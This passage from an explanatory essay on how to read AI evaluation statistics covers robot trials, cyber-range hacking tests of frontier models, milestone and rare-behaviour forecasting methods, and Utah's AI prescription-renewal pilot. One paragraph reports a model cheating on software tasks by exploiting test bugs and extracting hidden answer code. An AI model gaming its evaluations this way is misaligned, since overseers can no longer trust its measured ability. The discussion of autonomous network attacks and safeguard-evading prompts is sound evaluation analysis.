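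The study also has weaknesses. The team found afterwards that a coding error had affected the models' training data. It also tested only one trained copy of each policy, although chance in training means a second copy might do better or worse. A company that retrains a policy by the same recipe therefore cannot assume the new copy will perform as well as the old one. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

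### What repetition on one bench misses

Wald's test limits the effect of luck only under the conditions tested, which can be very narrow. In the towel-folding trials, each policy attempted five starting arrangements ten times each. As with office tasks, repeating these trials gives little evidence of how a policy would handle a different arrangement.

Changing the objects can affect the success rate more than changing the policy. Snyder and colleagues tested one spill-cleaning policy with a white towel and a short blue mug, and it succeeded in 80 percent of 50 trials. The same policy succeeded in 28 percent of trials with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, so the first result is sound evidence only about the white towel and the blue mug.

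The position of the equipment also affects the results. Arkhangelskiy tested policies that move objects from one bin to another. One model's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides. That was more than the gap between the two best models.

Toyota tests the policies in random order, so changes in daylight affect them all about equally. This does not measure how well any policy would perform in a darker room. The team therefore ran separate trials with unfamiliar objects, clutter or a different robot station, and used simulation to vary the lighting, colours and camera positions. Success rates fell on most tasks under these altered conditions. In simulation, the large models clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 under altered ones, so testing only ordinary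 conditions would have hidden much of their benefit.

As with the invoices, a tester who can run only 50 trials before a promotion decision should probably use 50 different arrangements, drawn from the places where the robot will work.

Resetting the table by hand creates two further problems. First, people tend to put objects back in convenient places, so the trials may be easier and more alike than real use. *Physical AI* also warns that shared setups and operators can make trials dependent on one another. Second, the person resetting the table repairs the damage from each failure, so the trials don't show how one failure can cause others. If an unattended arm knocks a part onto the floor, every later job that needs the part will fail as well.

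*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, does not reset between jobs, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. This is closer to unattended work, but jobs within a run are no longer independent trials. It recommends treating a whole run as the unit or otherwise allowing for the dependence. If each run is the unit, 20 runs of 50 jobs count as 20 results for Wald's test, not 1,000.

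### Choosing which video to publish

Many people know robots mainly from videos, and whoever publishes a video chooses which take to show. A robot that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A video of that success shows that the robot can do the task, but viewers can learn almost nothing about its reliability without knowing the number of attempts.

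Several successes in one unbroken shot are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A robot that fails half the time needs 62 attempts on average to succeed five times in a row, and a film crew could record that many in a day or two.

Selection can also distort percentages, just as the best of a thousand mediocre agents can score ten out of ten by luck. If a laboratory tests only 20 versions of a policy ten times each, and every version has a true success rate of 50%, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will score eight or better. A fresh set of trials on the chosen version would correct this.

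Arkhangelskiy publishes synchronised video and sensor data for every trial in the benchmark, including the failures, so that anyone can check the scoring. But even a full archive doesn't show attempts made before the official count began. A company that wants others to rely on its trials has to announce beforehand when the count will start and which version it will test.

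## Hacking tests: rare successes and what no success proves

Viewers can learn little from a video of one successful take about whether a robot could work alone. A single run in which an AI model takes over a company's network is more alarming, because an attacker can keep trying and only has to succeed once. Harding and Sharadin thought one instance of hate speech might be enough to worry about, and the same is surely true of hacking.

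A company that wants to release a model without safeguards against hacking has to show that the model hardly ever succeeds at hacking, so the cautious figure is the highest success rate compatible with the test results. The cautious figure for promoting the invoice agent is the lowest compatible rate, because the manager has to show that the agent rarely fails.

### Three successes in ten attempts

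Some of the clearest public figures come from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that the British government's AI Security Institute builds to test AI models. A model gets a goal and a starting point, and has to plan and carry out the whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

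Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 9 percent or as high as 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence for each limit. Nobody would trust an office agent more on the basis of that result. But even at 9 percent, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Luck also doesn't plausibly explain three completed 32-step attacks.

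According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. The AI Security Institute reports that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but a second model with the same ability is little reassurance about the danger.

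A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time, so ten attempts each are too few to show that it is better.

### No success in ten attempts

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

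The highest success rate compatible with n failures in a row comes from the formula for a failure-free run, with successes and failures exchanged:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate (95% confidence) | Attempts needed for better than even odds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2 |
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 24 |
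| 300 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 232 |

Ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26 percent. Even at 5 percent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. A model that succeeds 15 percent of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about one time in five, and would succeed three or more times almost as often. So if the older Mythos Preview also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the two versions could be equally capable.

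The last column is always about 23 percent of the first, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.05) is 0.23. An evaluator who has seen only failures therefore cannot rule out that the model would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in about a quarter as many tries.

Even odds are also far more than most people would want to allow. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that an attacker with m attempts has at most a 1 percent chance of any success. The number of failed test runs needed is

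n = m × ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298 × m.

For an attacker who can make 100 attempts, the test would need about 29,800 runs. The median run on the Institute's hardest range cost $168 for one recent model, and at that price the test would cost about $5 million. A large laboratory could pay that, but the result would apply to only one network, one version of the model and one way of running it.

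The test setup can matter more than the number of runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games, and on the leaderboard for one of them no frontier model had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after the company changed the test software to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. A thousand failures under the old settings would have given a very low upper limit on the model's success rate, which would have understated what the model could do.

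Budgets have a similar effect. The Institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A model that declines to attack anything will also fail every attempt, but in Harding and Sharadin's terms it has not "tried", so its failures provide no evidence about its ability. Evaluators who want to measure that ability therefore test models with safeguards off.

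### Zero Energy

In late 2026 two models succeeded every time on Zero Energy, a range that their predecessor could not solve at all. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in this one. They spent five months on it, and the Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

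The AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time the Institute used it. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost | Lower bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
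| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | 0% |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's bound to 66 percent.

News coverage often gave a time of about five hours (e.g. Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest of the 12 runs took that long and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long.

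Every completed run succeeded, so the cost per success is the cost of a run, $168. If a model succeeded only one time in ten and its failures cost as much as its successes, the average cost per success would be $1,680. That would not deter many criminals, so a low success rate is weak protection when attempts are this cheap.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If it had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Institute thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, compared with 86 for GPT-6 Astra. Its failures on Zero Energy are good evidence that the newer models are better, but not that it is safe.

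### The setup error

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a statement in which the Institute described their position as one of "assumed compromise". In effect, the models started as attackers who already had a foothold inside the network.

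More runs could not have corrected the mistake, because every run shared it. The lower bound of 78 percent applies to taking over the network from a foothold inside it, and the test provides no estimate of how often the model would get in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

The configuration mistake probably does not explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start. It also does not undermine the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker begins with access too. It matters more for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the company's highest level of cyber risk, which the Institute says its results support. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, and an attack that starts from a foothold may not count as end-to-end. But real networks contain configuration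 mistakes too, so it seems right to count these runs as successes when deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards. They are weaker evidence of whether a particular company's outer defences would hold.

METR (2026) had a related problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of such cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. Someone deciding whether to promote a coding agent should count the cheating runs as failures, but some of them might reasonably count as successes in a test of whether a model can break into things it should not.

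Other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than it would be on many real networks. No security team was watching, one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. The models had no internet access or human help, which presumably made the attack harder. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the Institute told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill in this environment, but it doesn't extend to networks with people defending them.

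All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show very little about what share of hardened networks the model could take over. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks by themselves.

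### A flaw found in 8 of 100 runs

People who defend software can benefit from rare successes too. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Heelan (2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 to look for flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no tools or agent software. As a trial, Heelan first gave it code with a flaw he already knew about and repeated the request 100 times.

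The model found the known flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and raised 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none of 100. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true success rate could be as high as 3 percent, the same rate observed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

With a larger amount of code, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But another of those runs found a flaw that Heelan had not known about, CVE-2025-37899. Willison (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, quotes Heelan as saying that, as far as he was aware, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of that kind.

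o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent for its success rate. If the true rate was 8 percent, a test of ten runs would have missed the flaw 43 percent of the time, and an evaluator might have concluded that o3 could not find it. At that rate, an evaluator would need 36 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

For a defender, the runs are the cheap part. In the first trial, o3 produced 36 reports of a flaw, of which 8 were right, so a person would check 4.5 reports on average to find a correct one. Suppose a run costs $1 and an expert needs an hour, at $100, to check a report. Finding the flaw then takes an average of 12.5 runs and 4.5 checks:

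12.5 × $1 + 4.5 × $100 = $462.50.

Checking makes up 97 percent of that. If a program could do it at almost no cost, the total would fall to about $12.50.

A low success rate is therefore useful when retries take few resources, a wrong answer does no harm before someone checks it, and checking is easy. Searching for software flaws can meet all three conditions, so pass@k is the right measure for it.

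Since 2025, models have taken over much of the work that people did around o3's answers. In controlled tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws by itself, and the Astra models built their own tools and ran their own experiments. A model that can test a suspected flaw can discard many of its own false alarms, which removes much of the burden in the calculation above. This helps both attackers and defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

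### Milestones

When a model never succeeds, its partial progress can show how close it came. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but its failures are less reassuring because it averaged 16 of the 32 steps. If every step carries the same risk of failure and a run ends at the first failure, that average implies about a 95 percent chance of passing each step and about a 22 percent chance of completing all 32. The same calculation gives Mythos Preview a 46 percent chance of completing all 32, but it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Both estimates are higher than the observed rates, which could be due to chance or to a few steps being much harder than the others.

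Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed a more careful version of this idea at Google DeepMind. Evaluators divide a task into milestones and measure how often the agent passes each one. If it fails a milestone, they put a correct solution in place and let it continue from there. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the separate rates:

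r = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If an agent passes each of five milestones 30 percent of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.24 percent, or one success in about 412 attempts. Twenty tries at each milestone would give a rough estimate of this rate, whereas 20 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly all fail.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the milestone method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using tasks that agents solved often enough to measure the true success rate directly. The milestone estimates varied less than plain success counts, but they were too low for many realistic tasks. The method assumes that the agent has to pass the milestones in order, so it leaves out other routes to the goal.

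The product can also be wrong because an agent that reached a milestone by itself may be in a better position to continue than one given someone else's solution. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of understanding a system at the start, and always finishes if it does. If it is also tested from four later milestones, starting each time from an unfamiliar solution, and passes each test half the time, the estimate is about 3 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. The estimate can also be too high if the evaluators' solution is tidier than anything the agent would have produced.

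For a dangerous capability, underestimating is worse than overestimating. The method is also limited for Zero Energy, because its designers planned no route through the network and so could not have listed in advance the milestones that a successful attack would pass.

### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues' second method uses a human expert. At each step the agent proposes N possible actions, the expert picks the best, and the agent carries on from there. If it completes the task this way, the evaluators reduce the estimated success rate to allow for the help. Each choice among N proposals divides the estimate by N, so T choices give

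r = (1/N)ᵀ.

With ten proposals at each of five steps, the estimate is one in 100,000. This is correct if exactly one proposal in ten would have worked at each step. If three of the ten would have worked, the true rate is 0.3⁵, or about one in 412, which is 243 times as high. If all ten would have worked, the agent did not need an expert, but the estimate is still one in 100,000.

Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on every task they tried, and by more than the milestone method did. They attributed this to the correction factor. The procedure may still be useful without the estimated rate. If an agent fails even when an expert picks from its ideas, that is better evidence of inability than an unaided failure, provided the expert can recognise a good idea. That condition is becoming harder to meet as models devise attacks their evaluators have not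 thought of.

Højmark and colleagues recommended using established statistical methods for rare events, such as importance sampling. In importance sampling, testers deliberately make the rare outcome more common, then correct the average by weighting each result by its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat both plain sampling and a method based on the model's internal activity. However, they tested small models, and the behaviour was a single output fragment, which is far simpler than a 15-hour attack.

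### Extreme-value forecasts

A model that answers billions of requests may meet a few that trigger behaviour no test has shown. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour from a small test set. For each request, they estimated the probability of the unwanted behaviour. Developers can measure even an extremely low probability of a specific answer, because they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word fragment.

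The forecast depends on the most dangerous requests in the sample.

1. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

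Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous one triggers the behaviour once in a million tries and the tenth most dangerous once in a billion. The test would almost certainly contain no example of the behaviour, but a line through those two points predicts that the most dangerous of a million requests would trigger it about 1.7 percent of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours including giving dangerous chemical instructions and seeking power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had used to fit the line. The method gave useful predictions for several behaviours, but its forecasts are sensitive to a few data points. In the example above, if the tenth request triggered the behaviour once in 100 million tries instead of once in a billion, the forecast would fall from 1.7 percent to 0.3 percent. The forecasts could be too high or too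 low, whereas expert best-of-N consistently gives underestimates.

The method also needs test requests that resemble real ones. Its forecast may be much too low for an attacker who searches for wording that defeats the safeguards, because that attacker is not drawing requests at random. The method is better suited to predicting how often a released model will misbehave with ordinary users than to predicting whether a model can take over a network.

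Later work applied similar reasoning to repeated attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) predict pass@k for large k by fitting a beta distribution to success rates across problems. They also devote more of the testing to the hardest problems, where a few attempts are least informative.

### How laboratories count one success

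Laboratories have used different rules for a task that a model solves only occasionally. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in N attempts, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge. OpenAI's safety reports that year used pass@12 (at least one success in 12 attempts) for hacking puzzles. In Anthropic's 2024 autonomy tests, the warning level for Claude 3 required the model to pass at least half of the tasks, with a success rate of at least 10 percent on each.

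The number of attempts makes a large difference to the first kind of rule.

| True success rate | Chance of a success in 5 attempts | In 12 attempts | In 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 96% |
| 30% | 83% | 99% | Over 99% |

A task that the model solves 5 percent of the time would probably count as unsolved after 5 attempts and as solved after 30. Ten attempts at a task with a success rate of exactly 10 percent would all fail about a third of the time, so the 10 percent cut-off is less precise than it looks. It also treats a 5 percent success rate as a failure, although an attacker who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

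OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking has no minimum success rate. OpenAI defines it by what a model "can" do without human intervention, such as developing working attacks on many hardened real-world systems. In August 2026, the company delayed the release of Astra because of this threshold. Axios wrote that the model had reached critical hacking abilities, but OpenAI said only that, on preliminary results, it "cannot rule out" that level.

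Under that rule, uncertainty counts against release, which is appropriate because ten or even a hundred failures cannot rule out the capability. The disadvantage is that some models will be restricted unnecessarily. OpenAI has reduced this problem by limiting who can use the capability. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for the public, according to Thesis9, and offered a version that refuses less often to a smaller group of approved security users, whose use it still monitors.

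## Prescription renewals in Utah: 250 reviewed cases before autonomy

Few organisations write down in advance how many cases an AI system must handle before it may act alone. Utah did so in October 2025, in an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians check the renewals of the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. After that, the AI can send renewals itself.

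The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for twelve months. In return, the company agreed to keep to a list of 192 drugs in nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs. The AI may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

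A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The AI compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a physician.

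The state treats an escalation as correct behaviour. This gives the AI a safe option in difficult cases, but an AI that escalated everything would save no work. The agreement therefore also includes a measure of how many requests the AI approves.

### Three phases

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
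| 3 | All later ones | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement removes supervision in stages, as California's permits for driverless cars do. The AI is promoted between the first and second phases, when physicians stop approving each renewal in advance.

Under the agreement, the count covers patients across the whole programme. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes it the same way. But in January 2026 Becker's reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that all nine classes had to reach 250 before the first phase could end.

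The state has since amended the rule. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each class now advances separately after 250 of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must also approve each move to the second phase.

The new rule requires up to nine times as much evidence, but its weakness is that it counts prescriptions, and someone who takes a 30-day supply can renew the same drug several times. As with repeated invoices, those renewals provide little evidence of how the AI will handle a new patient.

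The agreement lists three measures for the first phase: the AI's approval rate, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's system. It sets no minimum for any of them. Because it sets the length of the test but not the number of failures allowed, officials still have to decide afterwards what counts as passing.

Utah's newer pilots, in which AI can recommend a new treatment, do have a pass mark. Physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a condition under which it has to refuse or escalate. In one of these pilots, the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check the first 100 patients in advance and the next 400 afterwards. An AI with a true agreement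 rate of 90 percent would still have about a 6 percent chance of scoring 95 or more out of 100.

Doctronic was still in the first phase a year after the agreement was signed. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. The agreement's first term ended that month, and the state says that any extension is not automatic and that the office decides whether to grant it.

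### What 250 clean cases can show

If physicians find no errors in 250 independent cases, the rule of three puts the error rate at no more than about 1.2 percent. The table also gives the chance that a mistake the AI makes once in 200 renewals would appear at least once in the reviewed cases.

| Reviewed renewals, no errors | Highest error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of meeting a 1-in-200 mistake |
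|---|---|---|
| 28 (one class's equal share of 250) | 10% | 13% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 99.8% |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine classes) | 0.13% | Over 99.9% |

An error rate of 1.2 percent would mean 12 bad renewals in every 1,000. That might be tolerable for vitamin D but would be much harder to accept for a drug that prevents strokes.

The bound also applies only to the mix of drugs that patients happened to request. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 cases come to 1.3 per drug. Counting 250 cases in each class helps, but the classes differ in size. The original list has 50 drugs under inflammation and pain, including ibuprofen, asthma inhalers and prednisone, and five under the prevention of blood clots, so the average is five cases per drug in the first class and 50 in the second. A drug that makes up one in 200 requests in its class has a 29 percent chance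 of not appearing among the first 250, and the AI would still be allowed to renew it once the class advanced.

Even this much evidence takes a long time to collect. From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these figures from data Doctronic gave the state, and that the broadcaster KUER published them on October 22.

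Fewer than 600 renewals have been completed, so at most two of the nine classes can have reached 250. Under the original rule of 250 in total, the whole programme could probably have advanced already. At the same pace, the 2,250 renewals needed across all nine classes would take nearly three years, and longer if patients rarely request some classes. A pilot can run for at most three years, including both possible extensions.

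### Sampling after promotion

If the AI makes a particular harmful mistake once in 200 renewals, the second phase would almost certainly reveal it, because 1,000 reviewed renewals have a 99 percent chance of including at least one such mistake. The patient might already have taken the drug by the time of the review, but physicians would at least know about the problem.

In the third phase they review only 5 to 10 percent of renewals. The pilot completes at most about 67 renewals a month, so they would review three to seven of them. The chance of catching the mistake in a given month, calculated with the same formula as pass@k, is then only 2 to 3 percent. The table shows the chance over a year. Its middle row assumes that patients make requests at the 2026 rate and that the AI completes all of them.

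| Renewals a month | Mistakes in a year | Chance of catching one, 5% sample | Chance of catching one, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4 | 18% | 33% |
| 257 | 15 | 54% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 95% | 99.8% |

Each bad renewal has a 5 to 10 percent chance of being sampled for review, so the AI makes on average 10 to 20 of these mistakes by the time a physician catches one, or twice as many if reviewers overlook half of the mistakes they see. A busier service finds the mistake sooner, but just as many patients are affected first.

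A fixed number of reviews would suit a small pilot better than a fixed percentage. At five minutes each, reviewing all 67 renewals in a month would take less than six hours, so physicians have little reason to stop reviewing every renewal until the volume is much higher. They could also review every blood thinner renewal and only a few vitamin renewals. August AI, which has agreed to a later renewal pilot in Utah, starts with lower-risk drugs from a list that the state sorts by risk, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

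The sample matters most when the software changes. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes training the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly updating its guidelines. If an update introduced a fault in the third phase, the full review used in the first two would no longer be in place to catch it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of this "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

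Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but does not specify which findings would bring back full review. The rules for the newer treatment pilots require physicians to resume reviewing every case after a severe adverse event, which the company must report to regulators within 24 hours.

### 91 percent, 97 percent and 13 flagged renewals

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent too cautious.

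For 1,000 cases, those percentages work out as follows.

| | Physician content to renew | Physician wanted further checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

The 91 percent is 655 out of 720 cases, which excludes escalations. With escalations included, the physician and the AI agreed in 848 cases, or 85 percent. If excess caution is treated as harmless, the figure rises to 94 percent, because only the 65 cases in the top right count as problems.

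Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 percent agreement and no adverse events. Its figure probably covers a different period and may treat requests for more information differently. If two-thirds of those requests counted as agreement, 91 percent would become 97. Doctronic would meet the newer pilots' 95 percent pass mark only with the higher figure. The lower figure seems fairer, because a physician who asks for a blood test has disagreed with the AI's assessment that it had enough information.

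Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had earlier cited an even higher figure, a match with physicians in more than 99 percent of cases. The figure may come from a study of 500 urgent-care visits that Doctronic cited in its proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Two of the study's authors are the company's founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of visits, and the study did not test prescription renewals, so it is weak evidence about the pilot.

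In the data to September, reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is at least 2.2 percent of the nearly 600 completed renewals, and the rate is higher if reviewers didn't check all of them. At a rate of 2.2 percent, an AI would have about a 0.4 percent chance of completing 250 cases without such a flag. In the second phase, about 22 of its 1,000 renewals would go to pharmacies before the physicians objected to them.

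A flag does not mean that a patient came to harm. After about three months, the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then on a published scale, from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". But the 13 flags would rule out promotion under any failure-free rule. Officials who want to promote the AI anyway should say how many flags they would accept, and of what severity.

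The 2,317 requests are also hard to reconcile with the five-month data. The AI completed at most about a quarter of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The 2,317 may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. If so, the agreement rates cover only the cases that reached a decision.

### Agreement with a physician as a measure of safety

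High agreement can come from easy cases. In the five-month data, physicians were content to renew in 742 of 1,000 cases, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 74 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement corrected for chance is about 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, based on 85 percent observed agreement and 61 percent expected by chance. Doctronic's AI is clearly doing more than approving everything. However, physicians wanted further checks in 258 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI missed about a quarter of these, recommending renewal in 65. The 91 percent figure does not show this.

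The physicians who review the first-phase renewals work for Doctronic or under contract to it. They may well be conscientious, but Doctronic benefits if the AI advances. Reviewers who see hundreds of sensible recommendations may also start to approve them quickly. The state is now checking the data with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. For the newer treatment pilots, the state requires two independent physicians to approve each early prescription, and the medical board chose a physician to oversee the reviews at Nolla.

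Counting only the cases in which both physicians disagree with the AI removes many false alarms, but it also leaves out some real problems. If each physician notices a real problem 70 percent of the time, and they judge independently, both notice it only 49 percent of the time. Thirteen cases flagged by both would then suggest about 27 real problems.

Two simple checks would make the agreement rate more informative. The state could add renewals with known errors to the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. It could also mix in renewals that ordinary physicians had approved, without telling the reviewers which were which. Reviewers' flags on those renewals would provide a baseline for judging whether 13 flags is worse than normal practice, just as human crash rates provide one for Waymo's crash count.

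Even if the physicians agreed with the AI in every case, both could be wrong, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease, both may approve the drug. The case then counts as a success, and the mistake would show only in the patient's later health.

Doctronic has to report harm it learns of, but a patient whose condition slowly worsens may never connect the decline with a renewal. Even if the company learned of every case, finding no harm in 600 renewals would still be compatible with a true rate of one harmful renewal in 200.

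### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. They also argued that a renewal is a fresh clinical decision, in which a physician reconsiders the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. According to Nonalgorithmic, the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' medical histories or situations have often changed after six months.

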